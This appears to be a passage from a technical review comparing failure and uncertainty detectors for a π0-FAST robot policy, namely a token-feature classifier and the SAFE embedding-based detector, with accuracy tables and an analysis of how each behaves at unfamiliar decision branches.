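Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on random subsets of the data, then teaching a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew, and the method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images. A robot monitor built this way would need little compute to run, but it would first require training several large policies.

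### A classifier over token features

Karli and colleagues combine EU with three other features of each action token: its entropy, AU, and −ln p for the chosen token. A transformer with about 300,000 parameters processes the features of all tokens in an action chunk, in order, and outputs a help score between 0 and 1. It can use patterns that an average would hide. For instance, moderately high values throughout the chunk might indicate a problem, even if a single high value at an early token might be harmless.

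They trained one version on an expert's labels for individual steps and another on the outcomes of whole rollouts. The outcome version assumes that a successful rollout never needed help and that a failed one needed it at least once. It combines the step scores ℓ_t, before their conversion to probabilities, as

(1/6) · ln Σ exp(6ℓ_t),

which is close to their maximum. If one step scores 2 and nine steps score −2, the result is 2.0, whereas the average is −1.6. One alarming step is therefore enough to predict failure.

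The table gives results for the version with step labels, tested on step labels. The last column, inferred from the other figures, is the accuracy of a monitor that never requests help.

| Training rollouts | Test rollouts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Familiar | New positions and objects | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
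| Both | Both | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

With new positions and objects, the classifier missed 57% of the steps that needed help, up from 22%, while false alarms on harmless steps rose only from about 7% to 12%. A policy that is confidently wrong in unfamiliar scenes would produce this pattern, because its token features would resemble those of a policy that is doing well.

Outcome labels take less work to collect but are poor for locating problems. The classifier trained on them found only 19% of the steps that needed help under familiar conditions, although it predicted the outcome of whole rollouts with 0.81 accuracy.

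In live tests, the version with step labels raised an average of 0.7 alarms per successful rollout and 7.1 per failed one. The version with outcome labels raised fewer, 0.1 and 1.6, but its first alarm in a failed rollout came about two steps later.

The classifiers partly transferred to a different π0-FAST policy in the LIBERO simulator. A classifier trained with step labels from all the real-robot rollouts predicted simulated outcomes with 0.82 accuracy, compared with 0.94 for one trained on simulated rollouts. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because failed LIBERO attempts run longer than successful ones.

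None of these results shows what EU contributes. Karli and colleagues never removed EU from their classifier or tested it alone. Their classifier outperformed the entropy threshold, but it also had three more features, access to the order of the tokens, and training on labelled examples, any of which could account for the improvement. The trained networks of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also beat average entropy without using EU.

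### A detector on the policy's internal features

*SAFE* trains its detector on the policy's final-layer embeddings, which determine the logits and so contain any information carried by the size of the logits. From labelled rollouts, the detector can learn whether logit size helps predict failure and, if so, whether larger logits indicate a higher or lower risk.

The researchers built two versions. One gives the embedding e at each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds the values up:

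s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t)),

where g is a small network and σ squeezes its output into that range. Training pushes the sum towards t in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version, a recurrent network, carries a memory from step to step and outputs one score between 0 and 1. Both have only one or two layers, to reduce overfitting to the training tasks.

The labels apply to whole rollouts, so every step of a failed rollout counts as a failure, even before anything has gone wrong. Suppose 50 rollouts pass the same branch and 5 of them fail later because of a weak grip. If nothing in the early steps predicts the weak grip, the recurrent network's ideal score at the branch is the failure rate, 0.1, regardless of the token entropy.

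*SAFE* uses failed rollouts because a policy can succeed at unfamiliar tasks, which makes novelty alone a poor sign of failure. When the robot dropped a pot in one π0-FAST rollout, the embedding entered the region where failures cluster. On tasks new to the detector, SAFE's two versions reached a ROC-AUC of 77% and 78%, averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, compared with 74% for the best embedding distance.

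### What happens at a new branch

Both kinds of detector estimate how often similar moments led to failure, and neither separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If the training rollouts include many successful grasps of mugs in the open, the detector learns to assign a low risk of failure to an even split between left and right there.

The failure risk a classifier learns depends on the mix of rollouts in its training data. Suppose 40 successful rollouts with mugs and 10 failed rollouts with teapots have identical token features. A classifier that uses only those features learns a failure risk of 20% for both objects. With 10 successful mug rollouts and 40 failed teapot rollouts, it learns a risk of 80% for both, and with an alarm threshold of 50% it raises an alarm at every mug.

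Suppose the robot has to choose between two equally good bins, and none of the detector's training rollouts contained this choice. Karli and colleagues' classifier may identify the entropy peak as brief and raise no alarm. But an even split in token probability for the teapot can produce the same peak. Entropy and −ln p are then the same in both cases, and only AU and EU can differ at that token. Whether they do depends on the size of the logits, which training does not determine. The missing test of EU therefore matters most for choices absent from the detector's training rollouts.

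*SAFE*'s detector has more information to use, since the final layer may represent bins and teapots differently. But it is trained only on the labelled rollouts, so its score at the bins is an extrapolation, like the policy's output for the teapot. The detector could raise a false alarm at the bins or miss a bad teapot grasp.

The experiments don't show how often this happens. The unseen LIBERO tasks in *SAFE* were new only to the detector. Karli and colleagues' rollouts with new positions and objects used the same four tasks, so they probably contained few new choices.

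### The four cases

Case B has two rows here, because a branch can be familiar to the policy and still be new to the detector.

| Case | EU from the logits | Classifier over token features | Detector on internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar, one way | Low if the top logits are large | Quiet | Quiet |
| B: familiar, several ways, branch in the detector's training | Low if the top logits are large | Quiet if similar patterns led to success | Quiet if the branch led to success |
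| B: familiar, several ways, branch new to the detector | Low if the top logits are large | Quiet only if the pattern resembles harmless ones | Unpredictable |
| C: unfamiliar, confident | High or low | Usually quiet | Alarm if the features resemble earlier failures |
| D: unfamiliar, spread out | High or low | Alarm if similar patterns led to failure | Alarm if the features resemble earlier failures |

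An engineer can stop a detector's false alarms at a new branch by adding successful rollouts through that branch to its training data. If the detector uses only token features, it will then also assign a lower risk to a teapot scene where the token probabilities are split just as evenly. A detector that uses internal features can avoid this if the policy represents the two scenes differently and the labelled rollouts include failures with teapots.
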